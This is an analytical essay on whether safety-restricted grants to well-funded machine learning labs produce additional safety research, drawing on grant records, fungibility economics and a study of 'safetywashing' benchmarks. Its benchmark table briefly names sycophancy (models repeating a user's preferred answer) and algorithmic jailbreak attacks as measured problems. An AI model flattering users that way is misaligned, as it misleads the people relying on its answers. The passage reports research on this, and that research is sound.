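# Do Safety-Restricted Grants to Well-Funded Machine Learning Professors Pay for Additional Safety Research?

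## How safety grants reach labs that already have money

AI safety research is technical work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, which they might do by pursuing goals their designers did not intend. Since 2015 a few philanthropists have paid for part of it through grants to established professors of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The grants are earmarked, meaning that recipients may spend the money only on AI safety. The main funder in the early years was Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It looked for leading researchers, who seldom lack money, and their labs already had students, computers and several other funders.

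### What a lab spends and who pays

A lab's principal investigator, the professor who leads it and is responsible for its grants, spends most of the lab's money on people. A grant, fellowship or teaching post usually covers tuition and a living stipend for doctoral students in computer science at American research universities. Postdocs, who are researchers on short appointments after the doctorate, draw a salary. Many universities pay professors for only nine months of the year, and the professors take "summer salary" for the rest from their grants. The next largest expense is computing, either on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most machine learning) that the lab owns or on rented time in a data center. The university adds a charge for buildings and administration, known as overhead or indirect costs.

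A "well-funded" lab is well funded compared with other professors' labs, but no university lab can match the computing budgets and salaries of leading AI companies. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The average stipend for a computer science doctorate was roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

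American universities spent $3.96 billion on computer and information sciences research in fiscal 2024, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government's statistical office for science. The federal government supplied 66% of the money, universities 22%, business about 5% and nonprofit organizations about 3%. The two largest federal funders were the Department of Defense, at $1.15 billion, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, at $910 million, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. These totals cover all academic computing, and a famous machine learning lab probably gets more than the average share from industry.

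The official categories also hide some of the money that matters most here, the flexible funds a lab may spend on any research. Under the instructions for the *Higher Education Research and Development Survey*, which collects these figures, a university reports an unrestricted gift received through its own charitable foundation as university money. A company's no-strings gift to a professor can therefore appear in the university's 22% instead of under business. Professors also can't spend all of that 22%. Across all fields, universities put $30.2 billion of their own money into research in fiscal 2024, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures*, but $7.1 billion of this was overhead that outside funders had not reimbursed. Another $1.9 billion was cost sharing, the university's contribution to projects with an outside sponsor.

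Most of a lab's income comes with some restriction. A federal award supports the project in the proposal. A fellowship supports one named student, who can often choose the topic. Companies fund labs through research agreements with a defined task and through gifts that let the professor choose the work. The most flexible funds are usually unrestricted gifts and the start-up package, which is money a university promises a new professor on hiring.

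In 2016, for example, Stuart Russell already had several sources of funding when he was about to receive a large safety grant. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy listed his existing funding as about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had begun funding AI safety research the year before; about $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; and about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Russell had also applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years.

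### Gifts, grants and contracts

Outside money reaches a university as a gift, a grant or a contract, and the three differ in what the professor owes in return. Administrators classify the money by its terms rather than by the funder's label. Private foundations "almost always" call their payments grants, according to the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), even when the university would book the money as a gift.

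A contract is the most restrictive of the three. The funder buys something specific, such as a prototype or a technical report, which the university must legally supply. A grant supports a described project, usually without requiring a specific product. The University of Illinois System distinguishes grants from gifts by their reporting requirements and from contracts by their lack of specific deliverables.

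Many universities handle grants and contracts together as "sponsored projects". According to Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (2022), a sponsored project there typically has a statement of work, a line-item budget, regular financial reports and audits, and a requirement to return any money left unspent at the end. The University of Oregon's *Treatment of Gifts and Sponsored Projects at UO* also lists stricter terms that a project may have, including a sponsor's right to inspect lab notebooks and a penalty for non-performance.

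A gift comes with far fewer requirements. The professor may still write a proposal, but Stanford University does not treat it as a commitment to a specific line of inquiry. The donor gets progress reports and a summary of spending, but has no claim on the results.

A donor can still restrict a gift to a particular purpose. Stanford agrees to use a restricted gift as the donor specifies. If that becomes impossible, it needs the donor's consent to change the purpose, or a court's if nobody can find the donor. The University of California lets a donor name the area of work but keeps control of how it uses the funds. A professor who receives a safety gift on these terms must use it for safety work but can choose the projects. Both universities treat all federal money as sponsored, so the largest part of a typical computing budget comes with closer accounting than a philanthropist's gift does.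 That accounting covers spending from one account, so an auditor can confirm that a safety grant paid a particular student's stipend without learning what the student would have worked on otherwise.

### The early grants

Open Philanthropy made four large awards of this kind in 2016 and 2017, worth about $10.7 million together.

| Professors | University | Year | Amount | Length | Average per year | Professor's time | Students |
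|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell (Center for Human-Compatible AI) | Berkeley | 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million | Not given | Not given |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 years | $334,000 | About 20% of research time | About 3 |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | Berkeley | 2017 | $1,450,016 (two gifts) | 4 years | $363,000 | About 20% each | 4 |
| Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup | Montréal and McGill | 2017 | $2.4 million | 4 years | $600,000 | Not given | Not given |

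Russell's award launched a new center with seven other senior researchers at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. The other three awards went to research programs inside existing labs, so they are clearer examples of safety grants to professors who already have money. Open Philanthropy (2017) described Bengio's institute in Montréal as one of the very top academic labs in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current AI, and as "already fairly well-funded".

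In March 2017, before awarding Liang's grant, Open Philanthropy gave Liang $25,000 to free up time to apply for it. Open Philanthropy then asked for a description of the planned research, which two technical advisors reviewed. They disagreed with Liang and with each other about the value of some parts but still recommended the grant. The proposed topics included robustness against adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model) and models that can detect when they cannot answer reliably. Open Philanthropy chose to leave the agenda open and debate it as the work went on.

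The other two grants were just as loosely restricted. Levine and Dragan meant to start with robots that behave badly because their designers specified the wrong objective, but Open Philanthropy left them free to change focus. Bengio could use the money for whichever safety projects he came to find most promising. Open Philanthropy's control came mainly through check-ins, about every six months with Liang, and after six months and then once a year with Bengio. It could also decline to renew a grant, and it expected not to renew Bengio's if half or more of the money went to directions it did not find promising.

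Liang's grant comes to about $111,000 per student per year, and Levine and Dragan's to about $91,000. That money also had to cover any computing, overhead and professors' salary. So in practice, the grants mostly paid for a few doctoral students and part of a professor's time.

Open Philanthropy wanted its grants to top AI researchers to build a pipeline of younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and further establish AI safety as a research field. Only the second aim directly concerns research done in the lab during the grant. A student who took up safety work because of Liang's grant and spent a career on it elsewhere would count toward the first aim. A well-known professor's name on a safety paper might help with the third, even if the paper would have appeared anyway. A grant could therefore be worth making even if it added little research in the lab that received it.

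### Lab funding in 2025 and 2026

Liang, Levine and Bengio got their grants during a fairly stable period for academic computing, and research spending in the field kept growing for some years afterwards. It rose 9.4% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, according to NCSES. Federal support has since become much less dependable.

The NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985 and down from an average of about 11,380 a year over the previous four years. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) takes these counts from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that with two weeks of fiscal 2026 left, the NSF had made 6,200 awards, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier, and had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1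 billion. The NSF's computing directorate had made 474 grants by early July, compared with a recent average of 838 by that date.

The number of awards fell partly because the NSF now mostly pays for multi-year awards in full at the start, so the same budget covers fewer new ones (Wen Lele, 2026, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*). The agency also put $1 billion into a central account, most of it for a program on large research challenges that include AI. The NSF's research account was the same size in fiscal 2026 as in 2024, but Widder (2026), in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition*, calculates that combined funding for its six traditional research directorates, including computing, fell 16%. Professors with ordinary proposals apply to these directorates.

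It is difficult to say how much this affects a given machine learning lab. The NSF paid for about 23% of academic computing research in fiscal 2024, less than the Department of Defense did, and a well-known professor can turn to more funders than most. But Agarwal reports that the bridge funds universities use to support labs between grants are running out, and that some universities have cut doctoral admissions. Agarwal writes for the association of leading American research universities, which is an interested party. A record class of 2,599 NSF graduate fellows offsets a little of the loss.

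Next year's budget is also unsettled. Senate appropriators have proposed a modest increase for the NSF and House appropriators have proposed a 20% cut, with a deadline of December 11, 2026, according to McKenzie (2026), *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. A congressional block on a proposed White House rule that would let agencies terminate active awards when their priorities shift ends the same day, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by AIBS, a biologists' society. If the rule takes effect, a four-year private gift may look much safer to a principal investigator than a federal grant of the same size.

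Funding for safety research has grown well beyond its 2017 level. By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into work on the arrival of transformative AI, though that total includes grants to nonprofits and individuals as well as universities. Governments and AI companies also fund this research. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs, started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round. The winners include professors at Stanford, Yale and MIT, as well as LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Shortlisted applicants worked through an execution plan and a budget with the institute's staff, which is much more than Open Philanthropy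 asked of Bengio in 2017.

Students' interests have changed as well. Safety was a fringe subject in most computer science departments when Liang got the grant, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher quoted by Transformer, now calls it a "super, super hot topic". A lab that has lost a federal grant has less other money to move around, so a safety grant may add more safety research than it once did. But a lab full of students who already want to work on safety might have done much of the work without the grant.

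If Open Philanthropy had never given Liang the $1.3 million, he would still have been a Stanford professor with other funders and other students, and some of the same papers might have been funded by another grant. Economists call money fungible when its recipient can offset a restriction on it by shifting other funds. The question is therefore how much more safety research gets done when a philanthropist pays a well-funded professor to do it than if the philanthropist had kept the money.

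## What fungibility means for a restricted grant

Fungibility is a matter of degree, since a lab may be able to offset only part of an earmark. Additionality is the safety research a lab does beyond its baseline, as a share of what the grant nominally paid for. The baseline is the safety research the lab would have done over the same years without the grant. If a grant pays three students to work on safety, and two of them would have done the same work with other funding, the additionality is one third.

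A lab can obey every condition of a safety grant and still do no additional safety research. Suppose a professor uses an unrestricted company gift to pay a student who studies adversarial attacks. When a safety grant arrives, the professor moves this student onto the grant and spends the company's money on a new student, who works on video generation. The student on the grant does safety research and the accounts are in order, but the lab does only as much safety research as before, and the added work is on video generation.

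Donors to poor countries have worried about this for decades. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) gives an imaginary example in which GiveWell, a US charity evaluator, donates $10 million to a vaccination program that a government would otherwise have funded. The government then spends its own $10 million on something less useful, so the donation has in effect paid for that. The World Bank's *How do we know we get what we pay for?* also argues that a donor who finances a project the government already planned is really financing the next project on the government's list.

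Fungibility is different from fraud, which would mean charging the safety grant for the student who works on video, and from waste, such as buying GPUs that sit idle. It is also separate from research quality. A lab new to safety could spend a whole grant on safety papers that are fully additional but nearly worthless, and another lab could use its grant to write excellent papers it would have written anyway.

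### A simple budget model

Economists often explain their standard model of restricted money with food stamps. The US program, now called SNAP, gives poor households a monthly benefit that they can spend only on groceries. A household that already spends more than that on groceries can use the benefit for food it was going to buy anyway and spend the cash it saves on whatever it likes. *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) shows formally that, in this model, the benefit is equivalent to cash for such a household. Economists call these households "inframarginal" (*SNAP and Food Consumption*, 2022).

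The model applies to a lab if we substitute safety research for groceries. Let G be the yearly safety grant and B the flexible money that the lab would have spent on safety without the grant. Let m be the share of an unrestricted gift that the lab would spend on safety.

If the grant had no restriction, safety spending would rise by mG. The professor can get the same result from an earmarked grant by spending all of it on safety and moving (1 − m)G of flexible money from safety to other work. This is possible only if the lab has that much flexible money in safety to begin with. If it has less, the professor moves all of B, and the grant becomes the only money in the calculation that still goes to safety. Safety spending has then risen from B to G. So the rise is whichever of the two amounts is larger:

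rise in safety spending = max(mG, G − B)

Dividing by G gives the additionality, max(m, 1 − B/G). The rest of the grant's value ends up in other work.

The table sets G at $334,400, the yearly average of Liang's grant, and m at 0.1. The values of B and m are invented and are not estimates for Liang's lab.

| Flexible money on safety without the grant (B) | Safety spending with the grant | Rise in safety spending | Additionality | Money freed for other work |
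|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $334,400 | $334,400 | 100% | $0 |
| $100,000 | $334,400 | $234,400 | 70% | $100,000 |
| $250,000 | $334,400 | $84,400 | 25% | $250,000 |
| $400,000 | $433,440 | $33,440 | 10% | $300,960 |

An earmark "binds" when it makes the lab do more safety research than it would have done with an unrestricted gift of the same size. Here it binds as long as B is below $300,960. Above that, the professor can undo the restriction completely, so the grant has the same effect as an unrestricted gift.

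The earmark increases safety spending most in a lab that would otherwise do little safety work. It can also increase spending in a lab that already does a lot, if the lab's other money is restricted too. Suppose a lab spends $400,000 a year on safety, but $350,000 comes from a federal award for a specific safety project. The professor can't move the award to other work, so B is only $50,000 and the new grant adds $284,400, or 85% of its value. This effect may not last, because the professor can choose not to seek another federal safety award when the current one ends.

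B also has to reflect what the lab would have done during the grant period without the grant, which may differ from what it did before. Suppose a lab spends nothing on safety when a four-year grant begins. Without the grant, its safety spending would have grown as students became more interested, from nothing in the first year to $100,000 in the second, $200,000 in the third and $300,000 in the fourth. The grant then adds $737,600 over the four years, about 55% of its total. An evaluator who looked only at the lab's earlier spending would put the figure at 100%.

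Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, provides some evidence on m by comparing nonprofits that received 567 unrestricted gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott with similar nonprofits that got nothing. Recipients passed on about a quarter of their new spending as grants to others and divided the rest in much the same proportions as before. A lab isn't a charity of this kind, but a reasonable first guess is that m equals the share of flexible money the lab already spends on safety.

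That guess makes the bottom row of the table look rather extreme. A lab that spends $400,000 on safety and has an m of 0.1 would need $4 million a year in flexible money. If it had only $1 million, m would be 0.4 and 40% of the grant would be additional. More generally, if F is a lab's flexible money, m is B/F. A higher B makes the earmark easier to offset, but the lab also puts more of any new money into safety. With both effects included, additionality can't fall below G/(F + G). For a grant of Liang's size, the minimum is 25% for a lab with $1 million in flexible money and 8% for a lab with $4 million. A professor's flexible money may therefore matter more than the lab's overall wealth.

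### When attention is scarcer than money

The model assumes that a lab would do more research if it had more money. But a famous professor's lab may be limited more by the professor's time than by money.

Suppose a professor has time to supervise eight students and already has the money to pay them all. An unrestricted gift would add no students, so m is close to zero. A safety grant for three students could still change what the eight work on. If flexible money already pays two of them to do safety research, the professor needs one more safety student to use the whole grant. Safety research grows by one student and other research shrinks by one. If flexible money already pays three or more to work on safety, the grant doesn't have to change anyone's topic, and the flexible money it frees goes to something other than students, such as computing. The professor can raise the limit of eight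 somewhat by hiring postdocs to help supervise.

Most academics seem to want more money. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered hypothetical grants to a nationally representative sample of researchers, who were very unwilling to accept less funding in return for a longer grant. But this was a choice between dollars and years of funding, so it doesn't show how researchers value their own hours. The researchers also weren't chosen for being well funded.

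Raising money takes time too. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) analyzes survey data in which US professors across all fields expected to spend about seven hours a week on fundraising and to bring in about $130,000 a year. At that rate, raising as much as Liang's grant would take about 18 hours a week, though a star machine learning professor surely needs far fewer. A grant that takes little effort to win therefore frees some of the professor's time as well as money, and the safety restriction doesn't apply to the hours saved.

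### The flypaper effect

A more serious challenge to the budget model is that money often stays where the donor put it. Economists call this the flypaper effect and first noticed it in grants to state and local governments. A town that receives an unconditional grant can cut taxes and so pass most of the money on to its residents. In theory, the grant should raise public spending only as much as an equal increase in residents' incomes would. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) puts the predicted rise at 5 to 10 cents per dollar for most US states. Many studies have found far more, and some estimates are close to a full dollar.

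Inman (2008), in *The Flypaper Effect*, reviews the attempts to explain this. The flypaper effect remained after researchers corrected for one suspected error, which was counting matching grants as unconditional aid. A matching grant pays part of the cost of each extra service, so it encourages spending, and misclassifying it would exaggerate the effect of unconditional aid.

Selection is harder to dismiss. If grants go to places that already wanted to spend more, spending will be high where there are grants, even if the grants cause little of it. For federal highway grants, a simple comparison suggested that states spent an extra dollar for each dollar they received. When Brian Knight corrected for the political process that allocated the grants, the data no longer supported an effect that large, though they were still consistent with a smaller one.

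Safety grants have the same problem. In *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it was "highly confident" that Liang "understands and shares our interests and values". That is a sensible thing to want in a grantee, but a professor who shares the funder's interests is also more likely to work on safety without the grant, so counting safety papers from funded labs would overstate what the grants added.

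Some studies avoid selection bias by using changes in aid that recipients didn't control. Inman describes four, with different results. Nora Gordon found that when new census figures changed federal aid to school districts, spending at first rose dollar for dollar, but the effect disappeared within three years. A study of Swedish municipalities found a dollar-for-dollar effect that lasted. Helen Ladd found a lasting effect of about 40 cents per dollar when a federal tax reform gave US states a windfall. Monica Singhal found that states spent about 20 cents of each dollar from a legal settlement with tobacco companies on tobacco control, although extra income had almost no effect on that spending.

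If the effect is real, it may occur because voters don't notice the grant, misjudge what public services cost them, or keep separate "mental accounts" for public and private money. Inman finds a political explanation more convincing, in which officials like to spend and voters can't fully control them. In New York, school districts with more than 20,000 students kept the whole grant in their budgets, while smaller districts treated grants much like residents' income.

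*On the effects of intergovernmental grants*, a survey by Lago and colleagues (2024), adds a less cynical explanation. Taxes do some economic damage, so a town with a grant can provide services more cheaply than a town that has to raise the money itself, and may sensibly provide more of them. The survey reports that recent studies in Italy, the Netherlands and Germany found spending increases of close to a dollar per dollar of grant money, but it calls knowledge of the subject "far from complete".

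Part of the disagreement may be about timing. Helm and Stuhler (2024), in *The Dynamic Response of Municipal Budgets to Revenue Shocks*, found that municipalities took up to five years to adjust their spending to extra revenue and more than a decade to adjust their taxes. They suggest that the flypaper effect may be mostly short-run and that the standard theory does better in the long run.

### Money with a stated purpose

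Most of this research concerns grants that a government may spend as it likes. A safety grant comes with a stated purpose, so earmarked taxes are a closer comparison. Crowley and Hoffer (2012), in *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, explain that a state can use a dollar earmarked for schools to replace a dollar from its general fund. Their analysis of 49 states found that most earmarked revenue did not raise spending on its official purpose.

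The studies they review are more mixed. In one, education spending rose by 60 to 80 cents for each dollar of lottery revenue earmarked for schools, but that was only 20 to 30 cents more than in states that didn't earmark their lottery revenue. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the earmark's effect.

Food benefits provide the most direct test of the budget model. Hastings and Shapiro used purchase records for nearly half a million regular customers of a US grocery chain. Households raised their food spending by 50 to 60 cents for each dollar of SNAP benefits, but by no more than 10 cents for each extra dollar of cash. The gap remained among households that already spent more on food than the benefit was worth, even though the model treats benefits and cash as identical for them. Hastings and Shapiro think mental accounting can explain the gap. In interviews at a food pantry, people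 often had different plans for extra benefits than for extra cash. But an earlier study of the original food stamp program found an effect of 16 to 32 cents, and its results were consistent with families treating the stamps like cash.

A lab that behaved like these households would increase its safety spending by much more than the budget model predicts. In the bottom row of the table, a grant of $334,400 adds $33,440 to safety spending. If 50% to 60% of the grant went to additional safety spending, the increase would be about $167,000 to $201,000.

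Money given for one project can also shift to other work within the same broad purpose. Van de Walle and Mu (2007), in *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid*, studied a World Bank project to repair rural roads in Vietnam. Local governments repaired less road than the aid should have paid for, but they built more new road. According to the World Bank's post, there was no effect on other kinds of infrastructure, so the money apparently stayed in transport. "AI safety" is also a broad purpose, so a funder who cares mainly about one kind of safety research could get more of another, even if the full grant adds to safety research as its terms define it.

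### Labs compared with governments

The political explanation for the flypaper effect applies poorly to a lab, which has no taxpayers to refund or voters to mislead, and where one professor makes most of the decisions. New York's small school districts, which behaved roughly as theory predicts, may be a better guide to labs than its large ones. According to the World Bank's post, a government isn't one big household, because competing interests inside it can keep money from moving, but a lab is much closer to a household.

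But households didn't follow the budget model either. Universities keep separate accounts for separate grants, so a professor can easily think of one account as "the safety money". A professor who has told a funder to expect three safety students may feel obliged to find three new ones, even if the terms allow moving existing students onto the grant. Wanting the grant renewed is another reason to find new students. The funder's regular check-ins could help, but only if someone asks what the rest of the lab is doing.

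A lab that already has safety students can offset a grant within a year or so, much faster than a municipality changes its taxes. The professor can move a student's stipend onto the grant almost at once and spend the freed money on a new student in the next round of admissions. If the lab has no safety students, the grant may add to its safety research for several years, because there are no safety stipends for it to replace and students halfway through a thesis can't easily change subject.

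A funder therefore can't take a percentage from the government studies and apply it to a professor. The budget model is probably too pessimistic about labs that already do a lot of safety work, since some professors will add more safety work than the accounting forces them to. The model is more reliable for labs that do almost none, because the flypaper effect also implies high additionality there.

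### What the grant is worth

Additionality doesn't settle whether a grant was a good idea, because the freed money also buys something. Let a be the additionality, s the value of a dollar of added safety research, and f the value of a dollar of whatever the freed money buys:

value per dollar of grant = a × s + (1 − a) × f

GiveWell reasons in a similar way about health programs. *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains that GiveWell estimates the chance that a grant changes what other funders spend on a program, and the value of what they would otherwise have done with the money. In 2024 it estimated a 65% chance that another large funder would pay for a malaria program in Togo if GiveWell didn't, and a 20% chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria. It valued the other funders' alternative spending at about 14% of the malaria program's value. By the formula, a dollar is worth about 44 cents of direct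 malaria spending in Togo (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14) and about 83 cents in Sokoto. A GiveWell employee called the probabilities "necessarily subjective guesses", and a funder of machine learning labs would also have to guess them.

The value of f is also harder to judge for a lab than for a health program. If the freed money pays for research that has no effect on safety, f is zero and only the additional work counts. But f could be positive if the money trains students who later move into safety. It could also be negative, because much machine learning research makes AI systems more capable, and a funder who fears that AI is advancing too fast may count some of that research as harm.

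Suppose such a funder sets s at 1 and f at −0.2, so that each dollar of freed money does a fifth as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good. A grant to the lab that would have spent $250,000 on safety anyway is still worth about 10 cents per dollar. A grant to the lab that would have spent $400,000 is worth about −8 cents per dollar, so the funder would have done better to keep the money, even though the lab spent the whole grant on safety.

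## Relabeling existing research as safety

The budget model depends heavily on B, the flexible money a lab would have spent on safety without the grant, and B depends on what counts as safety. A lab that does hardly any safety research under a strict definition may do plenty under a loose one. Relabeling means describing work already planned or under way as safety research without changing it.

Suppose a lab has $1 million a year in flexible money. It spends $50,000 on work almost anyone would call safety research and $300,000 on robustness and uncertainty, which only some people would call safety. If a grant of $334,400 a year covers only the first kind, the budget model predicts that the lab will add $284,400 of that work, or 85% of the grant. If the terms cover both kinds, B, the flexible money already spent on qualifying work, rises to $350,000, and the professor can undo the restriction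 completely. Then, if the lab divides new money the way it divides the old, only 5% of the grant, or $16,720, goes to the first kind, which the funder most wanted.

The argument that professors will often relabel existing research as safety has four steps, each open to objection. First, "AI safety" has no agreed boundary. Second, a lot of mainstream machine learning fits inside it, including work on robustness, uncertainty and verification (proving that a program meets its specification). Third, professors know their own plans better than a funder does. Fourth, professors can therefore offer the funder work they were going to do anyway, and a good part of the money will go to it.

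### Where safety research begins and ends

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They quote a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which set much of the early technical agenda and concerned harmful behavior that designers didn't intend. A 2021 definition from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues includes any machine learning research that makes the technology's adoption more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and extreme risks. Other researchers define the problem as the threat that very advanced AI poses to human survival.

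Harding and Kirk-Giannini sort these views into three conceptions. They favor the broadest, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Much of that work is peripheral under a second conception, which centers on catastrophe. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which tries to find and reduce hazards in engineered systems. Robustness and calibration research fits easily into this conception, but philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power does not.

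The broad conception makes relabeling easy because whether a project counts as safety research depends on its aim. Two labs could run the same experiment, one to prevent harm and one to build a better product, and only the first would be doing safety research. A professor who wants a safety grant can add a sentence to the proposal saying the project aims to prevent harm, and may well believe it.

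But even a vague boundary excludes a lot of research. A faster way to train video generators would probably not qualify under any of the three conceptions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that much ethical work on AI falls outside their own broad definition, such as research on how technology could improve political representation. Even if the field doesn't agree on a definition, a funder can write its own into the grant or reject proposals that it thinks don't fit the grant's purpose.

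Researchers who label mainstream work as safety research aren't necessarily being deceptive. They count robustness as safety work because unreliable systems can hurt people, which was true before safety grants existed.

### One project with two descriptions

Suppose a student is about to spend a year studying calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. The student plans to test five ways of correcting the confidence of standard image classifiers and see which works best on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data.

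The professor describes the project in an NSF proposal as a study of uncertainty estimates under changing inputs, with applications in medical imaging. The professor then writes to a safety funder that an AI system that can't detect its own errors may act confidently in situations its designers didn't foresee, and that the project will help such systems recognize their limits and hand decisions to people. Both proposals are accurate, and the student could run the same experiments and publish the same paper under either one.

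If the student carries on as planned and the results have little bearing on safety, the funder has paid only to relabel the research. That is a loss, apart from any good the lab does with the money the grant frees up.

The safety proposal might also change the work slightly. For example, an advisor to the funder might ask whether the models can decline to answer when an image is unlike their training data, and the student might spend two months of the year finding out. The funder would then have paid for twelve months of work, about a sixth of it additional. The grant could still be worth the money if those two months produce the only part of the thesis that matters for safety.

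Or the project may have been valuable for safety all along, and the new description is simply more accurate. The funder can be pleased with the paper and still have added nothing, because the NSF would have paid for the same year of work. A reviewer who asks only whether a project is good for safety will approve it even if the grant makes no difference.

A safety grant for an existing project may still pay for additional research if the NSF turns the project down or the lab loses an award it was counting on, because useful work would otherwise have stopped. This is more likely in 2026, when the NSF is making so few awards, than it was when Open Philanthropy made its early grants.

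### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A professor who relabels a project may also report results that look like safety progress but mostly reflect better models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studied how often this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. The title refers to presenting general improvements in capability as advances in safety.

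Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models, and took each model's value on it as its capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation can range from 100%, when the two rankings are identical, to −100%, when one is the reverse of the other.

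Some correlation between safety benchmarks and general capability is natural. Ren and colleagues found that pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with general capability is hardly more distinct from it than another capability test would be. They treated any correlation under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
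|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Accurate and well calibrated | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Answers language questions that fooled older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Well calibrated | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists text that an algorithm adds to a prompt to defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
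| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with model capabilities, so a lab could improve its results on them by training a larger model, without any new idea about safety. The benchmarks with negative correlations are better tests of safety research because they measure problems that grew as models became more capable, though those results are also more worrying.

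The two calibration measures have very different correlations, and the student in the example would have to choose between them. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what happened, so a lower raw score is better. It adds a penalty for poor calibration to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose an old model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A new model is always 95% confident but is right 90% of the time, so it is overconfident. Its score is 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0925, less than half the old model's. A paper that reported only Brier scores would show a large improvement, although calibration had become worse.

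Robustness tests also vary in how strongly they correlate with capability. Resistance to GCG attacks had a low correlation, but ANLI, which also counts as a robustness test, had a high one. In image models, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered images had a −41.8% correlation. A funder therefore learns very little from the word "robustness" in a grant proposal without knowing which kind it refers to.

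These correlations are limited evidence about research projects because they compare finished models, whereas an academic project often tests a method on a single model. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for such tests. Newer models have also probably had both more training and more safety work, so a correlation could partly reflect developers doing more of both. A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important.

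*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the same researchers' summary of the study, recommends concentrating on safety problems that larger models won't solve. This rule is useful to a funder worried about additionality because it takes into account what the rest of the world would have done. If the next generation of models will fix a problem anyway, research on it adds little in the long run, even if the lab would not have done it without the grant.

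Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, since researchers may describe their work in terms of safety to appeal to funders. They also say that people treat some papers as safety research because a well-known safety researcher wrote them. Both seem likely to matter for grants to famous professors, but the study examined benchmarks and collected no data on proposals, so it doesn't show how often either happens. Nor can its correlation test show whether a grant paid for additional research. A defense against GCG attacks would pass easily, even if the lab had been planning to work on it for years.

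### What professors know about their own plans

A professor knows which students have already started on which projects, which papers are half written and which other funders are likely to support the work. A funder usually sees a proposal and a list of publications. Technical advisors can judge whether the proposed work is sound, and they may hear some gossip, but finding out what the lab would do without the money is much harder.

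This advantage is greatest at the start of a grant. A professor can predict the lab's next year of work fairly well, but nobody in 2017 could say what a machine learning lab would be doing in 2021. When Bengio discussed the Montréal grant with Open Philanthropy, he had several possible research directions and only some initial ideas about how to pursue them. A lab can relabel only work it already has or can foresee, so relabeling should be a bigger problem in the first year or two of a grant than in the last.

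Professors who could relabel existing research as safety won't necessarily do so. Someone who has become interested in AI safety may want the money to try something new. The proposal can also influence the work, since a professor who has told a funder that a calibration project will help AI systems hand decisions to people may have to report on that part at the next check-in. But relabeling is tempting when the funder will want to see results, because a professor with a half-finished project that fits the grant's terms can show them quickly.

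### The nanotechnology precedent

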